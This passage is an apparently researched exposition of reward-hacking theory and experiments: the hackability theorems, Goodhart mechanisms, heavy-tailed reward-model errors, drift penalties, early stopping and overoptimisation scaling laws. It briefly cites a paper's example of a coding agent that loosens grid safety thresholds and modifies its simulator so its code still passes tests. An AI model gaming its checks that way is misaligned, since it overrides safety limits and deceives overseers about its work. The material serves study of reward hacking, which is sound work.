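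When the two planes through a policy inside the cube cross, they divide the neighbourhood of that policy into four wedges. Both rewards are higher than at the chosen policy in one wedge, and both are lower in the opposite wedge. In each of the other two, one reward is higher and the other is lower, so any policy there forms a hackable pair with the chosen policy. The only way to avoid this is for the two planes to coincide, with both rewards increasing on the same side. The corners of the cube are so few and far apart that there may be no hackable pair among them, but a set that includes a whole neighbourhood contains policies in all four wedges.

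The same reasoning works for tasks with many steps, because value is always linear in what Skalse and colleagues call visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count. When a language model writes a single output to a prompt and the whole output counts as one action, the visit counts are the probabilities of the outputs.

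Theorem 1 concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, which means at least one policy and every policy sufficiently close to it. On any such set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The proof first shows that a neighbourhood of policies corresponds to a neighbourhood of visit counts. This step is not immediate, because in a task with many steps, a small early change in behaviour affects which states the policy reaches later. The crossing-planes argument then shows that the two reward functions' planes must coincide within that neighbourhood. Because value is linear, planes that coincide there are parallel everywhere, so the two reward functions agree on the whole set.

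The theorem holds for the set of all policies in any environment with a finite number of states and actions. It also holds for smaller sets that might have seemed safer, because they still contain small open sets. One such set is the policies whose proxy value is within some positive margin of the best possible, however small the margin. Another is the policies that are nearly deterministic, for instance those that take one action with at least 99% probability in every state.

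*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a different way. It mainly studies agents that plan with a faulty simulation of their environment. Value is not linear in the simulation, so the proof uses gradients, the directions in which each value increases fastest. If the gradients of two values point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy can raise one value and lower the other. Reward hacking is a special case of this result.

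### Finite sets of policies

A finite set of policies contains no open set, and the result for finite sets is more favorable. In the original version of Theorem 2, Skalse and colleagues claim that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, and any reward function R₁, there is a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it.

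The proof gradually turns R₁ into its opposite, −R₁. During this change, the order of two policies must reverse, and they must tie before it does. At the first tie, no ranking has reversed yet, so the reward function at that point is unhackable with respect to R₁. It is not equivalent to R₁, because R₁ ranks one of the tied policies above the other.

This works only if some path from R₁ to −R₁ avoids trivial reward functions, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the original conditions do not guarantee one. With only two policies, another reward function can rank them the same way as R₁, which makes the two functions equivalent. It can also reverse the ranking, which makes them hackable, or rank the policies equally, which makes the new function trivial. These are also the only possibilities when all the policies' visit counts lie on a single straight line, because a reward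 function then determines only which end of the line is better, if either. The corrected theorem adds the condition that the visit counts are not collinear. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight that leaves the broader conclusions intact. The condition is easy to meet, and the eight deterministic cleaning policies meet it.

A guarantee of unhackability can be useful even if it covers very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its repaired reward function is unhackable with respect to the true reward on a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired reward. The fully optimised policy therefore does no worse than the reference policy under the true reward. The guarantee does not cover the intermediate policies reached during training.

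Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a reward function has a non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. The main obstacle is ties between policies, because a simplification must preserve every tie in the true reward, and each tie limits how the reward function can change. If many varied policies tie, the only options left may be to rescale the original reward or to give every policy the same value.

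Linearity also limits which distinctions a designer can erase. Suppose the owner decides that the attic doesn't matter when the bedroom and kitchen are clean. The attic's reward must then be 0, so the attic can't matter when the other rooms are dirty either. A smaller example with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. Only 12 of these orders correspond to any reward function, and making three policies tie forces the fourth to tie with them.

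A computer stores each parameter with limited precision, so every real training run involves a finite set of policies. Theorem 2 establishes that some unhackable proxy exists for such a set, but there is no particular reason to expect a reward model trained on ratings to be that proxy.

### What a reward model would have to get right

For a language model that writes one output per prompt, it is possible to write down exactly what equivalence demands. The learned reward would have to satisfy

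r_learned(x, y) = c · r_true(x, y) + d(x)

for every prompt x and output y, where c is a positive number. The term d(x) is the constant for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined, and it does no harm. But c must be the same for all prompts, so every difference in score, on every prompt, has to be right in proportion to every other. If policies can assign any probabilities they like, every non-trivial reward model that falls short of this is hackable.

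A reward model can be hackable even if it ranks every pair of outputs correctly. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 1.5. It ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always writes the middle output has an average score of 1 and an average true reward of 1. A policy that writes the worst output half the time and the best output half the time has an average score of 0.75 and an average true reward of 1.5. The first policy has the higher score but the lower true reward, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

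Under the true reward, always writing the middle output is worth as much as writing the best output one-third of the time and the worst output otherwise. Under the learned scores, that fraction is two-thirds. A policy that writes the best output between one-third and two-thirds of the time, and the worst output otherwise, is therefore better than always writing the middle output, but it gets a lower learned score on average. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea in a short proof for policies that may choose at random between entire plans.

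Ratings contain some information about these proportions. If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards as scores, they prefer the best output to the middle one 88% of the time, whereas the learned scores imply 62%. A few dozen ratings of that pair would reveal the discrepancy. However, the error in an estimated percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many. The theorem requires the error to be exactly zero, which no affordable number of ratings can achieve.

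#### Limiting drift does not restore unhackability

The penalty for drift does not guarantee that the policy stays in a safe region. Limiting the KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks the set of policies, but if the reference policy gives every output some probability, the remaining set still includes every policy sufficiently close to it. Those policies form an open set, so Theorem 1 still applies.

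In the three-output example, a small change in policy is enough for reward hacking. If the reference policy gives each output a probability of one-third, moving one percentage point of probability to the middle output, half a point from each of the others, raises the average score by 0.0025 and lowers the average true reward by 0.005. The divergence between the two policies is only about 0.0002 nats.

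Limiting drift does restrict how large such reversals can be. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average true reward can fall by at most 0.1. However, the definition of hackability counts a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one.

#### Networks cannot produce every policy

Theorem 1 may not apply to language models for a more technical reason. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens. Specifying an arbitrary policy for a single prompt would take nearly that many independent probabilities, while the largest InstructGPT policy had fewer than 10¹² parameters. The policies that such a network can produce form a thin surface within the space of all policies. Every policy on that surface is close to others that the network can't produce, so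 the set of policies it can produce may contain no open set, and the theorem need not strictly apply.

This doesn't make the reward model unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite sets without an open subset. One allows a non-trivial simplification of the true reward, but in the other, the same attempt at simplifying reverses the order of two policies. Their theory doesn't establish which of these a neural network resembles. The reasoning with gradients gives some indication, because it can be repeated with the network's parameters in place of its output probabilities. Unless the score and the true reward increase fastest in exactly the same direction, some small change to the parameters will raise one and lower the other. With billions of parameters, exact agreement would be a remarkable coincidence, so a developer probably can't rely on this gap in the theorem.

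### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that while unhackability guarantees that no hacking will occur, hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change from one policy in the set to another would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, but training may never make that change.

For the same three outputs, the table shows the average true reward of the policy that maximises the usual objective, including the drift penalty, when the reference policy gives each output a probability of one-third. In the middle column, the reward model gives the scores used above, which rank the outputs correctly. In the right-hand column, its error is worse because it scores the middle output highest, at 2.

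| Drift penalty λ | True reward with scores 0, 1, 1.5 | True reward with scores 0, 2, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 1.01 |

Both reward models meet the definition of hackable, but only the one with the scores in the wrong order leads to overoptimisation. With the scores in the right order, weakening the penalty always helps, and the policy approaches the best output. The same is true of any reward model that orders the outputs to each prompt correctly, because the true reward changes in proportion to its covariance with the score, which can't be negative when both increase together. Best-of-n sampling is also safe with such a reward model, since the highest-scoring output is the best one in the sample. With the scores in the wrong order, weakening the penalty first improves the true reward and then pushes it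 below its starting point, while the average score keeps rising towards 2.

Real reward models, including InstructGPT's, rank some outputs in the wrong order. Knowing that a reward model is hackable is therefore less informative than knowing how large its errors are and where they occur. Later theoretical work takes both into account.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that their definition is symmetric. Swapping the proxy and the true reward does not change whether a pair is hackable, so a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward counts against the proxy as much as the reverse. But if such a policy is complex, training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying. An agent might find one early in training and score well on the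 true reward, which would lead its developers to trust the proxy, and then get worse as optimisation continued.

They suggest relaxing the definition either to ignore reversals in which the true reward changes by less than some tolerance, or to measure how many pairs of policies are in the wrong order, weighted by how likely training is to encounter them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes the first approach for faulty simulations. It shows that an agent can avoid large reversals by planning only a limited number of steps ahead, where the limit depends on how inaccurate the simulation is.

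Even a large reversal need not be harmful in absolute terms. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that optimising a hackable proxy may produce either a beneficial or a detrimental policy. They compare a policy with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. By that standard, a summariser that has become slightly too wordy may still be well worth having. They find a related problem in a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts a policy as hacking if it does better than a chosen reference policy on the proxy but worse on the true reward. The reference policy may itself be very good, so a policy that does worse may still be beneficial.

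### Advice for people who train on learned rewards

Despite these reservations, Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using reward learning to obtain a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it. They also say that, with some care, reward hacking had so far "usually been avoidable in practice".

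The two statements are compatible only if "safely" means "with a guarantee". The theorem supports the claim that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but not the further claim that optimising them is unsafe. The reward model that orders all three outputs correctly is a counterexample to that further claim. The observation about practice dates from 2022, when developers optimised language models less strongly than they do now, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Dharna and colleagues argue that large models trained on internet data have not resolved these problems and can make them worse.

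Skalse and colleagues also warn that a reward written for one narrow task, such as summarising articles, may conflict with other things people care about. If one treats that reward as a proxy for human values in general, Theorem 1 applies, and the two are hackable unless they are equivalent. They suggest looking at alternatives to unrestricted reward maximisation, including imitation learning, constrained reinforcement learning and quantilisers, which choose at random among a range of good options instead of picking the highest-scoring one.

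Under the theorem, developers who keep the reward model have two precautions left. They can restrict which policies training can reach, and they can stop before the optimisation goes too far. Both require a way to tell when the true reward has started to fall. The reward model's score can't be used for this because it keeps rising. Someone has to judge the policy's outputs independently, which means paying experts for more ratings if the outputs are proofs or medical answers.

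## Proofs about small errors in a learned reward

Even an accurate reward model is almost certainly hackable, so a developer who has paid for many ratings still needs to know how much harm the remaining errors can do. The harm depends more on which outputs the errors affect than on their average size.

### Selecting on noise

Suppose that each score is the output's true reward plus a random error, and that both are normally distributed and independent of each other. A high score then reflects partly quality and partly luck. When a developer favours high-scoring outputs, the share of the gain in score that is real is

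Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)),

where Var stands for variance, the usual measure of spread. With equal variances, half of the gain is real. If both standard deviations are 1 and the developer keeps the best of 1,000 samples, the chosen output scores on average 4.6 points above a typical one, and its true reward is 2.3 points above. A perfect reward model would have found an output 3.2 points above.

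The same share applies to training with a drift penalty. At the optimum of the usual objective, the average true reward exceeds the reference policy's by r · σ · √(2 · KL), where r is the correlation between score and true reward and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Each further nat of KL adds less true reward than the last, but the true reward never falls. Even if noise makes up 90% of the variance in scores, a tenth of the gain in score is a gain in true reward. Independent normal noise therefore can't explain overoptimisation, although it does explain why scores exaggerate progress.

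David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms they distinguish behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which summarises their taxonomy, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It describes this as the easiest mechanism to beat, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. Discounting would not change which output wins in the earlier example, since it shrinks every score by the same factor, but it helps when some scores are noisier than others.

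Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the policy outside the range where score and quality were correlated. Raters may prefer the longer of two summaries when both are under 150 words, but that is weak evidence that a 2,000-word summary would be better.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the score depends on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour length because informative answers tend to be longer. Optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. This wastes optimisation but lowers the true reward only if the extra length itself makes answers worse.

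In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect its models to be capable of this, and warned that its measurements might not carry over to models that can do it.

### Low average error and rarely rated outputs

Developers usually test a reward model on outputs like those it trained on. A very low average error there is compatible with a disastrous optimal policy. Suppose that nearly all outputs to a prompt have a true reward of 0 and a score of 0. One output, which the reference policy writes once in a million attempts, has a true reward of −5 but a score of 5. The average error is 0.00001 points. Without a drift penalty, the optimal policy always writes the bad output. With one, the result depends sharply on λ:

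| Drift penalty λ | Probability of the bad output | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | −0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | −0.11 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | −4.99 |

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues prove the general result that a reward model can have a low average error on its training distribution and still have a bad optimal policy. This can happen because optimisation moves the policy to outputs that people rarely rated. The policy needs no information about the reward model's weakness. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that preferentially keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to make a rare error common.

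This fits RLHF well, since InstructGPT's reward model trained mostly on outputs from supervised models. More ratings would help only if they included the bad output. InstructGPT's raters ranked about 130,000 outputs. Even if these had all been answers to the same prompt, there would have been only about a 12% chance that they included an answer the model gives once in a million tries.

A limit on the largest error would give a guarantee. If no score is wrong by more than e points, the policy with the highest average score gets at most 2e points less true reward than the best possible policy, because its score can be at most e too high and the best policy's at most e too low. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a bound for best-of-n sampling that also grows with the largest error. But training on ratings reduces an average loss, and nobody can check every possible output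 to find the largest error.

Some errors do harm without making a bad output optimal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad output whose score is above the policy's current average but below the best output's score. Training with policy-gradient methods such as PPO can stall near such an output, which slows the improvement in true reward. A developer who sees training level off might pay for more optimisation when the remedy is to correct that output's score.

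#### Errors that more ratings would not remove

A small error can do more damage in tasks with many steps, because an agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, and reaches a goal worth a large amount, such as 20. It then returns to the common state and must wait a long time before it can try again.

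If the whole cycle takes about 100 steps, the best policy earns a true reward of about 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy mistakenly assigns the intermediate state a reward of 1. Staying there then earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, compared with about 0.21 for completing the cycle. The optimal policy for the proxy therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

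This kind of error can come from how people choose. Someone comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. The standard method attributes that preference to what the clip shows. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people choose this way between single steps, the learned reward equals the long-term value of each state plus a constant, even with unlimited data. In their example, this reward leads to the worst possible policy.

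The assumptions fit agents that act over many steps better than a chatbot that writes one complete answer, because raters who see the whole answer have no later steps in the task to anticipate.

### Errors with heavy tails

The drift penalty is supposed to keep the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Some policies then combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true reward can't be much higher than the reference policy's.

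Suppose that the probability of an error above t is t⁻². Errors above one million then occur once in 10¹² outputs. Consider a policy that writes outputs with errors near one million once in every 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average score is about 1,000 points higher. The divergence is approximately

α · log(α / q) = 0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02 nats,

where α is the new probability of these outputs and q is the old one. The true reward barely changes, provided that the outputs with huge errors are not also extraordinarily good or bad.

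A policy can exploit more extreme errors with even less KL divergence. Writing outputs with errors near one billion once in 100,000 attempts raises the average score by 10,000 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. By contrast, if errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 1,000 points would require at least 500,000 nats.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A run of 256,000 episodes that started from the reference policy would almost certainly never sample a one-in-10¹² output. It could get there only through intermediate outputs with increasingly higher scores. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that the outcome depends on training dynamics. A developer can rule out the problem by bounding the scores, but this introduces a new error when the true reward has extreme values, as a stock-trading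 agent's profits do.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that tails matter, using a simple model in which the proxy is the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

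#### What the scores of two reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous, but the other two sets of scores looked approximately normal.

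Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the team also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method developed for finding adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored only about two to three points above the chat model's average. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a minute part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, but the team found no sign that these models have errors of the catastrophic kind.

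A reward model can still be unsafe when its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the drift penalty raises the true reward without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. But experiments with learned rewards do find overoptimisation, and the team thinks the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward.

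In one of their examples, true rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores outputs within one point of the mean with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 2, and scores all other outputs exactly. The errors average zero at every true reward. Keeping only outputs that score above 0 gives an average true reward of 0.56. Raising the threshold to 1 increases the average to 0.74, but raising it to 3 reduces the average to 0.34, because most of the outputs kept are then mediocre ones with large positive errors.

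Kwa and colleagues say the true reward approaches 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the better mediocre outputs need a slightly smaller error in their favour to pass the threshold. Either way, the true reward stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would grow indefinitely. A reward model can therefore be right on average at every level of quality, have light-tailed errors and still cause overoptimisation.

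### Where the path of optimisation turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In the earlier example, a prompt has three outputs with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and scores of 0, 2 and 1.5. The possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always writes one particular output. Training starts at the centre and moves in the direction that raises the average score fastest.

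At first, the policy moves probability from the worst output to the other two, and the average true reward rises from 1.33 to 1.86. Then the probability of the worst output reaches zero, so the path hits an edge of the triangle and turns along it towards the middle output, which has the highest score. The average score continues to rise, from 1.79 to 2, while the average true reward falls from 1.86 to 1.

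With more actions and steps, the triangle becomes a many-sided shape in the space of visit counts. If the two reward functions, viewed as directions in that space, are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises until the path first hits a boundary. Each boundary changes the path's direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, using proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

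Their remedy is to stop training when the score starts rising too slowly. If θ is the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, training stops when the gain in score per unit of distance falls below sin(θ) times the fastest possible rate. Up to that point, reward cannot have fallen under any true reward function within angle θ of the proxy, but further training would lower it under at least one of them.

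In the three-output example, the angle is about 55 degrees, so the threshold is its sine, 0.82. When the path turns, the rate drops to 0.24 of its initial value, and the rule stops training there, where the true reward is highest. A developer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees would use a threshold of 0.17 and continue training until the true reward fell to 1.

The stopping rule also loses true reward when the proxy is harmless. If the scores are 0, 1 and 1.5, which is the correct order, the angle is about 22 degrees and the rule stops training at a true reward of 2.2, although further training would raise it to 3. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

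The method is hard to apply to RLHF. Estimating visit counts in large environments takes a lot of resources. The angle also gives equal weight to every possible output, so errors on meaningless strings count as much as errors on plausible answers. Finally, the developer needs a reliable upper limit on θ, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with expert judgement, which brings back the cost of expert ratings.

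### Correlation under the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the states and actions of a base policy, which represents the behaviour for which designers chose the proxy. In RLHF, the base policy is the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

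One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when everyone drives normally. But a policy that maximises average speed has the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

This definition is much less strict than Skalse and colleagues', under which scores are hackable if they put any pair of policies in the wrong order. Both sets of scores in the three-output example are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. The scores 0, 1 and 1.5, which have a correlation of 0.93 with the true rewards, are not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because maximising them leads to the best output. The scores 0, 2 and 1.5 have a correlation of 0.58 and are hackable under both definitions,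 because maximising them lowers the true reward from the reference policy's 1.33 to 1.

Every proxy that is hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is also hackable under Skalse and colleagues', because the maximising policy and the base policy form the required pair. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does not cover all overoptimisation, since a policy may lose most of its earlier improvement and still do better than the base policy.

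Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (score gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, each in units of its own quantity's standard deviation under that policy. Here r is the correlation, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the new policy's outputs. The bound holds for errors of any shape, including errors that depend on quality. It requires only that the new policy avoids outputs that the base policy would never produce.

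At the turning point in the three-output example, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.29 points, and the actual gain is 0.52. For the fully optimised policy, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

For best-of-n sampling without repeated outputs, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). For normally distributed scores, the table shows the correlation above which the bound guarantees some improvement.

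| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 49 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | 0.99 |

The bound is conservative because it covers every possible relation between errors and quality. If the errors were independent normal noise, best-of-n would improve the true reward at any positive correlation. But a developer who knows only the correlation needs an extremely accurate reward model to justify strong optimisation.

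Chi-squared divergence is also sensitive to rare outputs that barely affect KL divergence. The policy in the heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about one million. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with a weaker penalty when the correlation is higher.

The definition suits RLHF because a reward model that predicts ratings well on the reference policy's outputs should correlate with the true reward there. For agents that act over many steps, the penalty has to compare visit counts instead of the probabilities of single actions.

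### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make a fixed reward safe for an extremely capable agent. Their main theorem assumes that

- the reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment;
- the agent then finds the policy that maximises this reward;
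- the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the true reward of another;
- which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to which outcomes are good.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is the performance of an agent that acts without any information and is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the performance of an agent that expertly maximises an arbitrary reward. For example, an untrained robot falls over, but a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it.

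Under these assumptions, the number of bits needed to avoid catastrophe is at least a factor for how rare safe outcomes are, divided by the highest probability with which the agent can bring about any particular outcome. The division is there because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the reward has to identify many.

If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline contributes 0.01, the first factor is about 2.3 bits. If the chance of reaching any given outcome is one in a billion, the requirement is about 2.3 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. At 67 cents each, 2.3 billion would cost about $1.5 billion.

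The theorem assumes that one outcome gives no information about another. This does not fit reward models, which are meant to generalise from rated outputs to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward and argue that the requirement could remain very large, but they still assume that one group gives no information about another.

The theorem also matters little for a chatbot whose reward depends only on the text of its answer. The chatbot can produce any text it chooses, so the probability of reaching a given outcome is close to one and the requirement is only a few bits. The theorem matters more for agents whose rewards depend on events they only partly control. The paper's example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and passed simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds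 that trigger protective shutdowns and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a theorem about weaker optimisation in the paper, which they call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy that, when optimised by some limited amount, does better than acting without information, provided that the uninformed policies are not all equally good in the actual environment. The theorem does not identify the right amount of optimisation.

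## Experiments in which the true reward is known

To find the right amount of optimisation, researchers have to measure the true reward repeatedly during optimisation, which is expensive with human raters. Neighbouring stages of training often differ only slightly, so each measurement takes many ratings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a small policy to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring the answers took about 700 hours of GPU time. At 17 cents a judgement, the lowest price in the earlier table of costs, human ratings of all 12.5 million answers would have cost $2.1 million.

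In these experiments, a program supplies the true reward. Some use games and simulations with a known score. Others use a gold reward model, a large reward model that replaces the human raters and whose scores count as the truth within the experiment.

### Games and simulations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games while hiding the score from them. The agents learned from expert demonstrations and from a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a program that knew the score made the comparisons. The team then trained a new agent from scratch on each game, using the reward model from the best run without updating it further. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

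Persistent reward hacking appeared only with these frozen reward models. When comparisons of the agent's current play kept arriving, any exploit soon appeared in the clips. Clips showing the exploit lost their comparisons, and the reward model adjusted. The true score sometimes dipped but recovered. This protection requires ratings throughout training.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty reward functions by hand as proxies for traffic control, pandemic restrictions, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid, then trained policies of very different sizes on them. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped abruptly once the policy passed a certain size. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example, one proxy rewarded average speed. Small policies still let a car merge onto the motorway,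 and only large ones blocked the ramp. That proxy correlated negatively with the true reward, but hacking also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive.

Researchers who plot the proxy and the true reward during optimisation usually see both rise at first. The true reward then levels off and falls while the proxy keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues explained this pattern geometrically.

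### A reward model in place of the raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave this curve a formula. The OpenAI team used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled the better one. The team held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. It then optimised policies against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO without a drift penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

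One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model.

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward is then

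R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are positive numbers fitted to each reward model. If b were zero, the gain would grow in proportion to d, as it does when the errors are independent normal noise. The number b therefore captures the damage that such noise can't explain. The team attributes it mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy outside its usual range.

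#### Where the curve peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at

d = a/(2b),

where the divergence is a²/(4b²) and the gain is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain is back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence.

Take an invented reward model with a = 1 and b = 0.2. Its peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and all the gain is gone at d = 5, or 25 nats. The standard formula for best-of-n converts these divergences into numbers of samples:

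| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

In this example, the gain from best-of-n stays within about 7% of its maximum between 100 and 60,000 samples, and drawing 200 billion samples is impractical.

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. The team found that without a drift penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows about in proportion to the steps and a long run can pass the peak. The second formula puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, and the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. This formula can't be right at the start of training, because it implies an infinite slope at d = 0. The team tried alternatives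 without that defect and found that they extrapolated worse.

Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. Compared by proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before that score began to fall.

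The team found the formulas by trial and error, so it matters whether they predict new results. It chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats) and reports that the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data. However, the team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which are the only scores a developer without a gold model can see.

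### What moves the peak

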